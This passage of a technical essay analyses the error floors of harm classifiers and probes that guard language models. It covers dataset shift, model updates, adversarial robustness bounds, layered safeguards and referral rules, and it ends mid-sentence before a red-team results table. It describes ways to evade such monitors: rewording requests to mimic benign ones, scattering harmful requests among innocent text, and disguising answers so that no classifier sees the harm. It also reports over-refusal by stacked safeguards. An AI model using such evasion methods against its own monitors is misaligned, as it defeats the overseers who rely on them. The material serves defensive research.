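Dubois and colleagues found a similar reversal with real image encoders. With the full training set, a linear probe was right 76% of the time on one encoder and 74% on another. With three labelled images per class, its accuracy fell to 37% on the first and 63% on the second. A team that compared the two on a small labelled set would have picked the encoder that does worse with the full training set.

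It helps to train a classifier on a quarter, half and all of the data before blaming the representation. If the error is still falling when all the data is used, more labels may be enough. If it has levelled off, the cause is more likely to be the classifier family, the representation or the text.

### Words alone

Harmful and benign datasets often use such different vocabulary that a simple word counter can separate them. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the final-layer activations of several language models and compared them with classifiers based on counts of words and short phrases. On new prompts from the training datasets, the probes were more than 98% accurate, and most of the word counters were more than 95% accurate. The probes' high scores therefore aren't evidence that they detected anything beyond vocabulary. They don't prove that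 the probes relied on vocabulary either, since two classifiers can reach similar scores in different ways.

Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each malicious prompt with something harmless and keep the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of the altered prompts. After GPT-4o paraphrased these prompts to remove the original phrasing, the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% of them as benign. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes had learned phrasing rather than harm.

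The activations may still have contained the difference between the malicious and altered prompts. The benign training examples were ordinary instructions and questions, with almost no harmless prompts phrased like the malicious ones, so training did not require the probes to separate the two. Wang and colleagues also plotted the activations in two dimensions, where the malicious and altered prompts overlapped, but such plots can hide a separation that exists in the full space. Training a probe on both kinds of prompt would be a better test.

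### Matched pairs

XSTest allows such a test because it has both 250 safe prompts with alarming words and 200 unsafe prompts that use the same words. For example, it includes "How can I kill a person?" as well as the question about killing a Python process. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on XSTest using four language models and tested them only on types of prompt left out of training. The probes' AUC was between 0.88 and 0.93, while the best classifier that saw only the text's characters reached 0.73.

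These activations therefore contained enough information for a linear probe to separate many matched pairs. The probes' remaining errors are weak evidence about the error floor. Each probe had fewer than 450 training prompts from which to learn weights for at least 3,584 activations, so some of its mistakes were probably due to limited data.

Tsatsos also tested the probes on prompts from a different source, OR-Bench, which contains prompts that sound harmful but that its automated moderation judged safe, along with others it judged toxic. The probes' AUC fell to between 0.67 and 0.84, while the text classifier's was 0.64. The probes' advantage ranged from 0.03 to 0.20, compared with 0.15 to 0.20 on XSTest.

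| Prompts | Share flagged by the four probes |
|---|---|
| Toxic (OR-Bench) | 59% to 81% |
| Harmful-sounding but benign (OR-Bench) | 29% to 42% |
| Ordinary instructions | 0% to 3% |

A false positive rate of 29% to 42% would be unacceptable in a product, but it isn't the irreducible floor, because the probes were not trained on OR-Bench prompts and used the default cut-off. Some of the "benign" prompts may also be mislabelled, since automated moderation produced the labels. Training new probes on part of OR-Bench and testing them on the rest would show how much of this error comes from the change of dataset.

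### Probes that fail on new datasets

The probes in Wang and colleagues' study failed most severely when the dataset changed. They were trained on ordinary instructions and one of two sets of harmful questions, then tested on two other harmful sets, HarmBench and AdvBench. The probes had been right more than 98% of the time, but they caught between 0% and 43% of the new harmful prompts. Using an earlier layer didn't solve the problem, and neither did logistic regression or a small neural network in a related test with the altered prompts.

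HarmBench and AdvBench contain only harmful prompts, so these "accuracies" are the share caught at one cut-off. A lower cut-off would have caught more. Tsatsos saw the same problem when a cut-off that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic ones in OR-Bench. But the cut-off can't be the whole explanation. One of Wang and colleagues' probes flagged none of HarmBench and 10% of a set of benign prompts, so it ranked those benign prompts above every prompt in HarmBench.

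The training data may have encouraged this. One of the harmful sets was called ForbiddenQuestions, and the benign set consisted mostly of instructions, so a probe could do well by distinguishing questions from instructions. Such a probe could mistake AdvBench prompts for benign ones, because they are written as instructions.

The final-layer vectors did not cause the 0% result. When the harmful training examples came from HarmBench, probes on the same kind of vector classified 98.6% to 100% of prompts correctly. The probes may have used style as well as harm, but the vectors clearly contained information that separated the two datasets. Most of the failure therefore comes from the change of population.

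Wang and colleagues also asked three of the language models directly whether each prompt was safe. The models classified 96.5% to 99.8% of the HarmBench and AdvBench prompts correctly, and at least 99.8% of the benign ones. The text of these prompts therefore contains nearly everything needed to classify them, and the floor of the text is very low on these datasets. (It could be much higher for borderline requests, which this test didn't include.)

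The models' correct answers don't show that the vectors read by the probes already contained the judgement that the prompts were harmful. A model that answers a question about a prompt does more computation than the probe could draw on, because it processes the question together with the prompt, and each layer can combine information from every token. The probe read one vector, which the model had computed without a question. The theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues implies that this vector probably did contain the necessary information in principle, but perhaps in a form that no small probe could use. A probe on the vector computed after the question, like Anthropic's suffix probe, would help to show how much the extra computation contributes.

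More flexible fitting can make such failures worse. Sim and Park measured the distance between the classes' scores on each probe, relative to the spread within each class. For fitted linear boundaries, this separation was 2.8 on the training datasets but only 0.85 on the three hardest datasets when they left these out of training. A simpler rule based on the distance to each class's mean had a much lower separation in training, 1.05, but a slightly higher one on the three left-out datasets, 0.96.

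### When the language model changes

A probe can also stop working when its developer replaces the language model underneath it. Two studies from 2026 reach opposite conclusions about how serious this is.

Tsatsos applied probes trained on four base models, unchanged, to two successors of each model, the developer's chat version and a version trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. In the successors, the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe prompt had rotated by 17° to 35°, but the probes' AUC on XSTest changed by no more than 0.03, and most of the larger changes were improvements.

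Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (*I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, 2026) trained classifiers to detect toxic comments from embeddings and then perturbed the embeddings. A perturbation of size 0.02, which they describe as a rotation of about 1°, cut the AUC from 85% to 50%, no better than chance. They conclude that developers must retrain such classifiers after every model update.

The disturbance turned a typical embedding by about 31°, much more than 1°. The main experiment added separate random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each of the embedding's 896 coordinates. The total length of the noise was therefore about 0.02 × √896, or 0.6, compared with the embedding's length of 1.

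That is similar to the angles Tsatsos measured, but the two angles describe different changes:

| | Tsatsos | Sahoo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the change | Real successor models | Artificial noise, shifts and rotations |
| What the angle describes | The direction between the two class averages | Each embedding separately |
| Pattern | Mostly shared by all prompts | In the main experiment, different for every comment |

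When all the embeddings rotate together, the classes stay as far apart as before. A fixed probe may lose some accuracy, but the floor doesn't change and retraining can recover the loss. The loss may also be small, because movement at right angles to the probe's direction doesn't affect its score. In Tsatsos's reasoning models, the old probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation that a newly trained probe achieved, more than expected from the angle alone. Random noise that differs for every request is worse, because it mixes the classes together and can raise the floor, so retraining can't fully undo its effect.

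Sahoo and colleagues report a similar collapse when they shifted every embedding by the same amount in the same direction. This is hard to explain, because a uniform shift adds nearly the same amount to every score of a linear classifier, which could make its cut-off wrong but should barely change its AUC. They acknowledge that their disturbances may not resemble real model updates.

They also report that harmful and benign comments were harder to separate in a chat model than in a base model. But the chat model had 4 billion parameters and the base model 0.6 billion, so the difference may be unrelated to chat training. Tsatsos compared models of the same size and found the opposite. New probes scored 0.02 to 0.05 higher in AUC on the chat versions.

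Tsatsos's evidence is stronger for real updates. Although it covers only four base models, it gives developers a reason to test a probe after each update. On the reasoning models, the old probes flagged 38–68% of the harmful-sounding but benign prompts in OR-Bench, up from 29–42% before the update. They ranked prompts about as well as before, but the old cut-off no longer suited the scores.

### Reading the pairs that look alike

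The last test needs people rather than more training. For each request in a held-out set, find the most similar request with the opposite label, using the classifier's own representation. Then ask people to read the closest pairs without seeing the labels. Suppose they read 50 pairs:

- In 30, they can't tell from the text which request is harmful. The text probably lacks the deciding context, and a better representation of the same text won't help.
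- In 12, they can tell the requests apart but disagree with a label. The team should fix the label or clarify the policy.
- In 8, the difference is obvious and the label is right. The fault lies with the representation or the classifier.

The 8 pairs need one more check, because two vectors can be close together and still differ consistently in the direction that matters for classification. A prompt about killing a process and one about killing a person might be near neighbours because they share most of their words, even though a linear probe can separate them. If a classifier trained on other pairs of this kind classifies the 8 pairs correctly, the representation preserves the difference. The closest pairs are also the hardest cases, so the proportions shouldn't be applied to all of the classifier's errors.

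Disputed labels may be more common than a team expects. Ferrao and colleagues chose prompts to which an earlier classifier had assigned a 35% to 65% probability of harm. Their annotators agreed with the original dataset's labels on only 72% of these prompts, and the annotators' chance-corrected agreement with each other was 0.55. When a classifier seems to have stopped improving on prompts like these, many of its "errors" may be disagreements with labels that another careful reader would have reversed.

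## Does the floor hold against people who try to avoid detection?

A Bayes error describes a fixed population of requests. Some people who want harmful help will change how they ask once a classifier starts to block them, which changes both the population and the floor. The 7% floor in the three-group example doesn't apply to requests that people write to get past the classifier.

### When harmful requests move

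Suppose the people who send the 500 harmful requests can choose which group their requests fall into, while benign users behave as before. The table gives the balanced error of two fixed rules and of a rule that the developer retunes for each new mix.

| Where the harmful requests fall | Flag only C | Flag B and C | Retuned rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original mix | 9% | 7% | 7% |
| All in B | 51% | 6% | 5% |
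| All in A | 51% | 56% | 44% |
| Same mix as benign requests | 50% | 50% | 50% |

If every harmful request falls in B, the retuned rule flags B alone. It catches every harmful request but also flags 10% of benign ones, so its balanced error is 5%. The floor has dropped from 7% to 5%, but a classifier that flags only C now misses every harmful request.

A fixed rule fails when harmful requests move to a group it passes, and its error can then exceed the 50% expected from a coin toss. A retuned rule's error never exceeds 50%, and it reaches 50% only if harmful requests are spread across the groups in the same proportions as benign ones. If harmful requests all move to group A, where most benign requests are, the error rises only to 44%. This lower error is of little help to the developer, because the retuned rule would have to flag 88% of benign requests.

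A limit on false positives makes adaptation more damaging. With a 1% limit, the best rule catches 42% of harmful requests in the original mix. If all the harmful requests move to B, it catches 10%, because the limit allows it to flag only a tenth of that group.

### What limits imitation

A harmful request is useful to its sender only if the answer contains the harmful help, which limits how closely the request can imitate a benign one. For example, someone who asks only for a bread recipe looks innocent but gets no harmful help.

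Let s be the share of benign requests that look, in the classifier's representation, like a request that would obtain the harmful help. A developer who flags everything of that kind misses no harmful requests and has a false positive rate of s, so the balanced error is s/2. The people seeking harmful help can stop any classifier from doing better by spreading their requests over those representations in the same proportions as benign users do. At each one, the harmful share is then at least as large as the benign share. The smaller shares add up to s, and half of that is the floor:

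**Worst-case balanced error = s/2**

If people can get the help only through requests in B and C, s is 12% and the worst case is 6%. If they can get it through requests in any group, s is 100% and the worst case is 50%.

This is a worst case because it assumes that people know the benign mix and can copy it. Account history that a sender can't easily fake should still lower s against such people, but a stated purpose that anyone can copy should not. If the model answers group A requests only in general terms, harmful users also gain nothing by moving to group A.

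### The same answer throughout a neighbourhood

Research on image classifiers usually limits attackers by distance instead of by purpose. An attacker may change each image slightly, and the classifier counts as correct only if it gives the right answer for every image within a set distance of the original. The lowest error any classifier can reach under this requirement is called the robust Bayes error.

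Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, derived an exact formula for the robust Bayes error of two equally common classes. This is the lowest error any classifier can achieve against an attacker. If the attacker can turn a benign example and a harmful one into the same input, any classifier gets at most one of them right. The robust Bayes error is therefore the largest number of such pairs that can be formed without reusing an example, divided by the total number of examples. Without an attacker, only identical inputs can form pairs, and the formula reduces to the one based on total variation distance.

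In the three-group example, suppose an attacker can move requests between A and B. Those groups hold 490 benign and 80 harmful requests, which gives 80 pairs. Group C gives 10 more, so the robust Bayes error is 9%, 2 percentage points above the ordinary floor. If the attacker can instead move requests between B and C, those groups give 60 pairs and A gives 10. The floor stays at 7% because the best rule already treats B and C alike.

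For Gaussian classes whose means are Δ standard deviations apart, an attacker who can shift each input by β standard deviations raises the floor from Φ(−Δ/2) to Φ(−(Δ/2 − β)). With a Δ of 3, the floor rises from 6.7% to 30.9% when β is 1. This formula applies when the attacker can move both classes towards each other. Benign users have no reason to make their requests look harmful, so a model of harm detection should move only the harmful class. The floor is then Φ(−(Δ − β)/2), or 15.9% in the same case.

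Dohmatob (2020), in *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness*, also derived bounds that depend only on the geometry of the two classes. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) extends this line of work to more than two classes and to other ways of scoring errors.

### The convolved distribution

Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, spread each input, with its label, evenly over its neighbourhood. This is a convolution, and it blurs the two classes into each other. They prove that the convolved distribution's Bayes error is never lower than the original's.

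The Bayes error of the convolved distribution is never higher than the robust Bayes error, because a classifier that is right everywhere in a neighbourhood is right at a random point in it, but it can be much lower. Suppose benign requests have scores spread evenly from 0 to 1 and harmful ones from 1 to 2, so the ordinary floor is zero. If people can shift a score by up to 0.1, a cut-off at 1 fails for the 10% of each class that lie within 0.1 of it. No other rule does better, so the robust Bayes error is 10%. The convolved distribution has a Bayes error of only 2.5%, because most random shifts don't cross the cut-off, whereas a determined person would choose one that does.

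Zhang and Sun therefore use a second formula that also counts inputs near the boundary. On an artificial dataset of two interlocking crescents, the ordinary Bayes error was 8.5%, the convolved Bayes error was 9.2% and the estimated robust floor was 14.3%. A classifier they trained had a robust error of 15.8%. On the photographs in CIFAR-10, with each pixel value allowed to change by up to 2/255 of its range, they concluded that robust accuracy can't exceed 67.49%. That implies a floor of about 32.5%, at least six times their estimate of the ordinary Bayes error.

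Classifiers have exceeded the 67.49% figure, so it is not a true limit. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, had already reached 68.2% with a method that certifies with high probability that no permitted change would alter the classifier's answer. That 0.7-point difference could be due to chance, but Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, report over 70% for a range of changes that includes all those Zhang and Sun considered.

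Two things probably made the bound too low. First, Zhang and Sun used kernel density estimates in 3,072 dimensions, far more than that method can handle reliably. Second, the formula applies the neighbourhood twice, once to spread the inputs out and again to require robustness from the spread-out points. For example, if every benign request scores −1, every harmful one scores 1 and people can shift a score by up to 0.8, a cut-off at zero makes no mistakes, but the formula gives a floor of 25%.

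Bhagoji and colleagues' method can instead underestimate the floor. They applied it to 2,000 images from each of two classes and found that the classes were very well separated when the limit applied to each pixel separately. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) proves that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists if images of different classes are always more than twice the permitted change apart. But a finite sample of photographs contains few near-identical pairs, so the floor can look close to zero when it isn't. Together, these results put the robust floor for CIFAR-10 at this size of change below 30%, and possibly far below.

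In a follow-up, *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy*, Zhang and Sun (2024) weaken the requirement by letting the answer differ on a small share of each neighbourhood. They prove that the best achievable accuracy rises as that share grows. The weaker requirement suits random disturbances better than determined users, who would look for the exceptions.

### What carries over to text

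The pairing argument works for any kind of input, but the percentages from images don't transfer to text, because text has no comparable measure of a small change. Zhang and Sun suggest counting edits, and give the example of a spam email that gets past a filter after one unimportant word is deleted. But changing one word can also turn a question about killing a computer process into one about killing a person. A neighbourhood based on edits would contain both questions, and a classifier that had to give them the same answer would perform worse.

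The same problem affects images. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports a classifier with 73.71% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. People also failed to classify many of the altered images it got wrong, so some of the apparent floor came from images that no longer clearly belonged to their original class. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) shows that the conflict between accuracy and robustness disappears if robustness is measured only on changes that preserve the true label.

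People who write requests can also reword them entirely instead of making small changes. For harm detection, the natural neighbourhood of a harmful request is all the requests that would obtain the same help. That set could be far larger than any neighbourhood in the image studies, and nobody can list all its members.

Guarantees for embeddings have a similar gap. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues, 2026) certifies image classifiers that read a pretrained model's embeddings, if those embeddings roughly form Gaussian clusters. The guarantee also requires that small changes to the image cause only small changes in the embedding. Completely rewording a request is a large change, so a similar certificate for text would not cover the main threat.

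### Differences that take too long to find

Like the encrypted message described earlier, a request can contain information that no practical classifier has time to work out. Suppose the harmful requests in group B differ from the benign ones in a detail that would take years of computation to find. The Bayes error is then only 2%, because a classifier with unlimited time could sort group B perfectly. Every classifier fast enough to use still has an error of at least 7%. In general:

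**Bayes error ≤ lowest error of any efficient classifier ≤ error of the deployed classifier**

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that for some language models, certain prompts lead to harmful output but are computationally indistinguishable from innocent ones. No sufficiently fast filter can tell the two kinds apart noticeably better than by guessing, so its balanced error is close to 50%. A filter with enough time could still separate them, so the gap in error between fast filters and slower ones can be as wide as possible.

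The results rest on different assumptions:

| What Ball and colleagues rule out | How much computation the filter may use | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt filter that works for every model | Much less than the model | Some puzzles take a set amount of time to solve, however one attacks them |
| The same, in two further versions | Any practical amount | Weaker cryptographic assumptions, but the model cooperates with malicious users |
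| An output filter that works for every model and every standard of harm | More than the model, within practical limits | The same kind of puzzle as in the first row |

Ball and colleagues constructed the models in their theorems for the proofs, and they acknowledge that these models may behave in contrived ways. They argue, however, that seemingly artificial weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks, such as the theft of over $60 million from Ethereum contracts in 2016. That is a good reason to take seriously the possibility that real models have the weakness, but it isn't evidence that any current model does.

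Ball and colleagues' theorems support the claim that no efficient filter can be guaranteed to work for every possible model. This is narrower than their conclusion that filters outside a model can't make it safe, because a filter could still work well for a particular model. The prompt theorem also assumes that the filter has no access to the model's internals while the model is in use. It therefore doesn't cover probes, which read activations the model has already computed, though this doesn't guarantee that a probe would succeed.

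Ball and colleagues point out that filtering outputs is easy when harmful output is easy to recognise. Their output theorem matters when harm is hard to judge, as with a complex business plan that subtly excludes certain clients. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) restates the proof and makes it clearer that the construction changes the standard of harm along with the model. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that any particular content policy is hard to enforce.

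A gap of this kind would also make the estimators described earlier inaccurate. If no efficient method can distinguish harmful requests from benign ones, no efficient estimator can distinguish their labels from coin tosses. With equal classes, such an estimator would report a floor of about 50% even if the Bayes error were close to zero.

Limited data can have a similar effect without any cryptography. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) describes a family of problems in which a perfectly robust classifier always exists, so the robust Bayes error is zero. On these problems, ordinary training can reach 100% accuracy on unaltered inputs, but every learning algorithm has an average robust accuracy below 51% because the training examples are not enough to identify the robust classifier.

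### Does harmful output level off above zero?

Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, looked for a floor in real language models. Their filters could query a model up to 64 times for each prompt before choosing an answer to pass on. They report that harmful output fell as this budget grew but levelled off above zero for every model and filter. These are the rates for their simplest filter, which samples several answers and picks the one with the lowest risk score:

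| Model | 1 query | 16 queries | 64 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 (3B) | 42% | 28% | 26% |
| Nemotron-Super (70B) | 31% | 18% | 15% |
| Nemotron-3-Super (120B) | 24% | 12% | 9% |

The rates had not levelled off at 64 queries. In all nine combinations of model and filter that Dutt and colleagues report, the rate fell by another 2 or 3 points between 16 and 64 queries. For the largest model in the table, each doubling of the number of queries cut the rate by about 16% up to 16 queries and by about 13% after that. If the decline continued at this pace, the rate would approach zero.

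Even a true plateau might come from the tools. Both the filter's risk score and the rule for deciding whether an answer was harmful relied on keywords. If a harmless explanation of a security flaw always contains the listed terms, the measured rate can't reach zero however good the filter is. Dutt and colleagues also found that educational framing got some of the remaining harmful answers past the filters. A filter that analyzed the answers' meaning might have caught these. Dutt and colleagues acknowledge that they used no human evaluation and that their figures are not definitive lower bounds.

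Their theory doesn't establish a plateau either. It starts from the observation that safety training usually makes harmful answers less likely but not impossible. That is reasonable, but a probability above zero can still be negligible. They then state that every filter with a limited number of queries must let some harm through. A filter that refuses every request is a counterexample, since it makes no queries and passes on no harmful answers. One of their lower bounds also shrinks towards zero as the number of queries grows.

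The refusing filter also shows why a "harm floor" differs from a Bayes error. Dutt and colleagues count harmful answers that get through but not harmless answers that a filter blocks, so a filter can always lower their measure by refusing more. They also used a fixed set of prompts, so their experiment doesn't measure how people would adapt to a filter. A more informative test would use human labels for the answers, hold the rate of wrongly blocked requests constant, and check whether harmful output still levels off as the filters improve.

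## What does a floor imply for defences built in layers?

AI companies rarely rely on one classifier. A typical system might screen each request with a guard model, read the language model's activations with a probe, and check the answer before the user receives it. The usual argument for adding layers is that one will catch what another misses. Extra layers can reduce excess error this way, but they can't lower the floor if they all read the same representation, because their combined decision is then another rule for that representation.

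In the three-group example, suppose one filter flags only group C and makes 90 errors, while another flags only group B and makes 480. A system that blocks whatever either filter flags blocks both B and C and makes 70 errors, so two weak filters together reach the 7% floor. Adding a third filter that uses only the group can't reduce the errors further, and if it flags group A, the total rises to 500.

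Real guard models leave a lot of excess error for other layers to remove. Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026), in *CorrectGuard*, ran three of them on 13 safety and security datasets. On average, the guards missed 46% to 59% of the prompts they should have flagged. GPT-5.4 then read each prompt and judged whether the guard's decision was correct. Because there are only two classes, reversing every decision GPT-5.4 judged wrong gives a new classifier. Its accuracy would be 84% for Granite Guardian (up from 58%), 79% for Qwen3Guard (up from 68%) and 83% for GPT-OSS-Safeguard (up from 69%). GPT-5.4 had the same text as the guards, so these gains came from removing excess error. The best combination would still be wrong 16% of the time, which puts the floor of the text at or below 16% for that mix of datasets.

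### Shared blind spots

Suppose two filters each miss 10% of harmful requests. If their misses were independent, only 1% of harmful requests would get past both. But suppose both filters miss the same 5% of harmful requests, because these look benign in everything the filters read. Each filter then also misses about 5.3% of the rest. If those other misses are independent, the two filters together miss 5% + 95% × (5.3%)², or about 5.3% of all harmful requests. Adding a third such filter lowers this to about 5.0%.

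Meanwhile, false alarms accumulate if any layer can block a request. The last column below assumes that each filter flags 10% of benign requests, independently of the others:

| Number of filters | Harmful requests missed, if misses are independent | Harmful requests missed, if 5% are invisible to all | Benign requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% | 19% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% | 27% |
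| 5 | 0.001% | 5.0% | 41% |

With the blind spot, the third filter catches another 0.25% of harmful requests and blocks another 8% of benign ones. The balanced error rises from 10% with one filter to 12% with two and 16% with three. The starting error rates are realistic. *TRACE* (2026) compares 18 guard models. PolyGuard-8B, one of the better balanced, missed 9.58% of harmful prompts and flagged 9.11% of benign ones.

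A general formula gives the share of harmful requests that two filters both miss. If their miss rates are p₁ and p₂ and the correlation between their misses is ρ, then

**joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))**

In the blind-spot example ρ is about 0.47. The joint rate can't exceed the lower of the two miss rates, but it can vary widely below that. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives the example of error rates of 10% and 5%. The joint rate is 0.5% if the errors are independent and 5% if they overlap as much as possible, so a team that has tested each filter separately could be wrong about the joint rate by a factor of ten.

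### How often do real filters fail together?

Gorbett and colleagues measured this overlap for 15 language models that judged whether claims were true, such as claims about which of two numbers is larger. In their text answers, the two models in a typical pair both accepted 13.3% of the false claims. Probes on the models' activations reduced this to 9.1%, but only because each probe was more accurate. Errors were about as correlated for probes (0.28) as for text answers (0.25).

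Choosing models from different families didn't help much either. With one kind of probe, it lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 and the share of false claims that both accepted from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, the correlation also fell, but the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. If two harm filters each miss 10%, lowering their correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 would reduce the joint miss rate from 4.2% to 3.3%. That would be a useful reduction, but independent filters would jointly miss only 1%.

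These were factual claims, so the correlations may not carry over to harm. But they show that a mistake two models share isn't necessarily part of the floor. Anyone can work out from the text how two numbers compare, so when two models both get it wrong, the mistake is excess error. Two harm filters could likewise share a mistake because they were trained on similar data, and a better classifier could then correct it without new information.

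*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the more accurate two models are, the more often they give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. This is a reason for caution about using strong models to back each other up, although it doesn't directly measure how often both miss the same harmful request. Two filters that can only flag or pass always give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, so the relevant measure is how often both are wrong at once.

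The closest test of real defences is by Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an older model that is easy to manipulate, and ran automated attacks that adapted to each defence. They then attacked some of the safeguards in combination:

| Safeguards | Attacks that succeeded | Best single member |
|---|---|---|
| Four different pairs | 66% to 76% | 65% to 73% |
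| Six together, without the guard model | 57% | 65% |
| All seven | 2% | 3% |

No pair did better than its stronger member. Based on their separate results, the six members together would have been expected to have a success rate of 47%, but the actual rate was 57%. When all seven were combined, the guard model accounted for nearly all of the effect.

But this isn't good evidence of shared blind spots, because most of the safeguards were so weak that they rarely changed the model's answer. Four of the seven left it unchanged on at least 770 of 800 attack prompts. None of the four pairs included the guard model. Alotaibi and Ahmed also found that the safeguards' failures were no more correlated than those of two runs of the same attack with no safeguard at all. Much of the correlation arose because some harmful answers were easier to elicit than others.

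The effect on false refusals is clearer. On 100 benign prompts, no single safeguard led to more than 39 refusals, but all seven together led to 83. Sixty of those 83 prompts were also refused when at least one of the safeguards was used alone. The other 23 were refused only when the safeguards were combined, because some safeguards alter the model's instructions or input, which can affect the others. On a second set of 400 benign prompts that sound harmful, the full stack refused 398. Ordinary requests would presumably be refused less often, since both sets contain prompts that resemble harmful ones.

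### Layers that read something new

A layer can lower the floor if it reads relevant context that the other layers lack, such as account history or earlier messages. Reading the model's answer can lower the floor for the question "did this exchange give someone harmful help?", because that depends on what the model wrote. But if the model computes its answer only from the request, the answer adds no information about the sender's purpose, so by the ordering of floors given earlier, reading it can't lower the floor for the question "does this person mean harm?"

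Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) show in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* that malicious prompts often don't lead to harmful answers. They gave 6,000 prompts to seven language models and had another model judge whether each answer complied with a malicious request. About half of the prompts had a malicious label, but only 8.5% got a harmful answer from any of the seven models. Of those, only 3.5% got one from all seven. A filter that reads only the prompt would have to predict which models will refuse.

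Mishra and colleagues also fine-tuned five classifiers to recognise harmful exchanges and tested them on prompts with and without the answers. For four of the five, adding the answers raised the share of harmful exchanges caught from 59–67% to 72–76%, and the share of flags that were correct from 46–49% to 58–64%. For the fifth, Llama Guard, the share of flags that were correct rose from 7% to 75%. The comparison probably exaggerates the value of the answers, because every classifier was trained on prompts with answers. A classifier trained on prompts alone might have done better in the test without answers.

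### Declining to decide

A classifier can also refer a request to a slower model or a person instead of deciding. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces the idea to work by C.-K. Chow in 1957. Chow's rule tells a classifier when to refer. Let a mistake cost 1 and a referral cost c. For a request with posterior η, flagging costs 1 − η on average, passing costs η and referring costs c. The cheapest choice is therefore to:

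- **pass** if η is below c;
- **refer** if η is between c and 1 − c;
- **flag** if η is above 1 − c.

Referral never pays if c is above one half, because a guess is cheaper.

In the three-group example, the best decision is wrong 41.7% of the time in group B and just over 2% of the time in A and C. For any c between 2.3% and 41.7%, the rule refers only group B. This sends 12% of requests onward and leaves 20 errors, or 2% of all requests.

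A reviewer still has to decide about group B. With the context described earlier, which splits the group in two, the reviewer makes 15 errors and the final error rate is 3.5%. A reviewer with only the classifier's information makes at least 50 errors, which brings the rate back to at least 7%.

With the context, 120 reviews prevent 35 errors, or one for every 3.4 reviews. The reviews are worthwhile if each costs less than 29% of what a mistake costs. This limit is lower than 41.7% because the reviewer is still wrong 12.5% of the time.

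When harm is rare, reviewers have to read many more requests to find each harmful one. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, they would read about 715 requests from group B, or 25 from group C, for each harmful one they found. Suppose reviewers are always right and a review is a tenth as bad as a false alarm. Group C is then worth reviewing if a miss is more than about 2.5 times as bad as a false alarm, and group B is worth reviewing if a miss is more than about 71 times as bad.

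Chow's later paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), notes that the error rate can be calculated from the referral rates alone. In the example with equal classes, referrals of group A (45% of requests) end when c rises past 2.2%, those of C (43%) when it passes 2.3%, and those of B (12%) when it passes 41.7%. Multiplying each share by its threshold and adding the results gives 0.45 × 2.2% + 0.43 × 2.3% + 0.12 × 41.7%, or 7%, which is the floor. This calculation needs no labels, but it does require correct posteriors.

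*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and referrals if the posterior estimates are wrong, and proposes separate thresholds for each class. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020) avoid estimating the posterior in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*. If a referral counts as 0.2 of an error (c = 0.2), it is enough to know whether η, the probability that a request is harmful, is above 0.2 and whether it is above 0.8. A team can train one classifier that treats misses as four times as bad as false alarms and another that treats false alarms as four times as bad as misses, then refer the requests on which they disagree.

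In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) distinguish ambiguous requests from novel ones, which are unlike anything in the training data. Only ambiguity reflects the floor, so a stronger classifier reading the same text might handle a novel request well. Chow's rule can also easily miss novel requests, because a classifier may give them confident scores.

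Referral rates can be high in practice. Faulkner and colleagues ranked the three guards' decisions by how likely they were to be correct. Even with the best rankings, only 37.5% to 52% of decisions could be kept if errors among them were limited to 15%. The other 48% to 62.5% would have needed further review. The datasets were hard, and the guards were wrong on 31% to 42% of all decisions.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

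Anthropic's earlier defence against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons used one classifier for prompts and another for answers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways around it. Attackers could scatter a harmful request among innocent material, so that it became recognisable only once the model began to answer. They could also have the model disguise its answer so that it made sense only alongside the prompt. In the second case, neither classifier had enough information to detect the harm, however well trained it was.

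The team therefore built an "exchange classifier", which reads the prompt together with the answer as the model writes it. This gave better information but used 50% more compute. To reduce the compute, they added a cascade, in which a lightweight classifier checks every exchange and escalates suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more compute. The final version uses a probe on the protected model's activations as the first stage.

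Paid testers tried to break each system. The table counts "high-risk vulnerabilities", meaning attacks that got answers to more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give:

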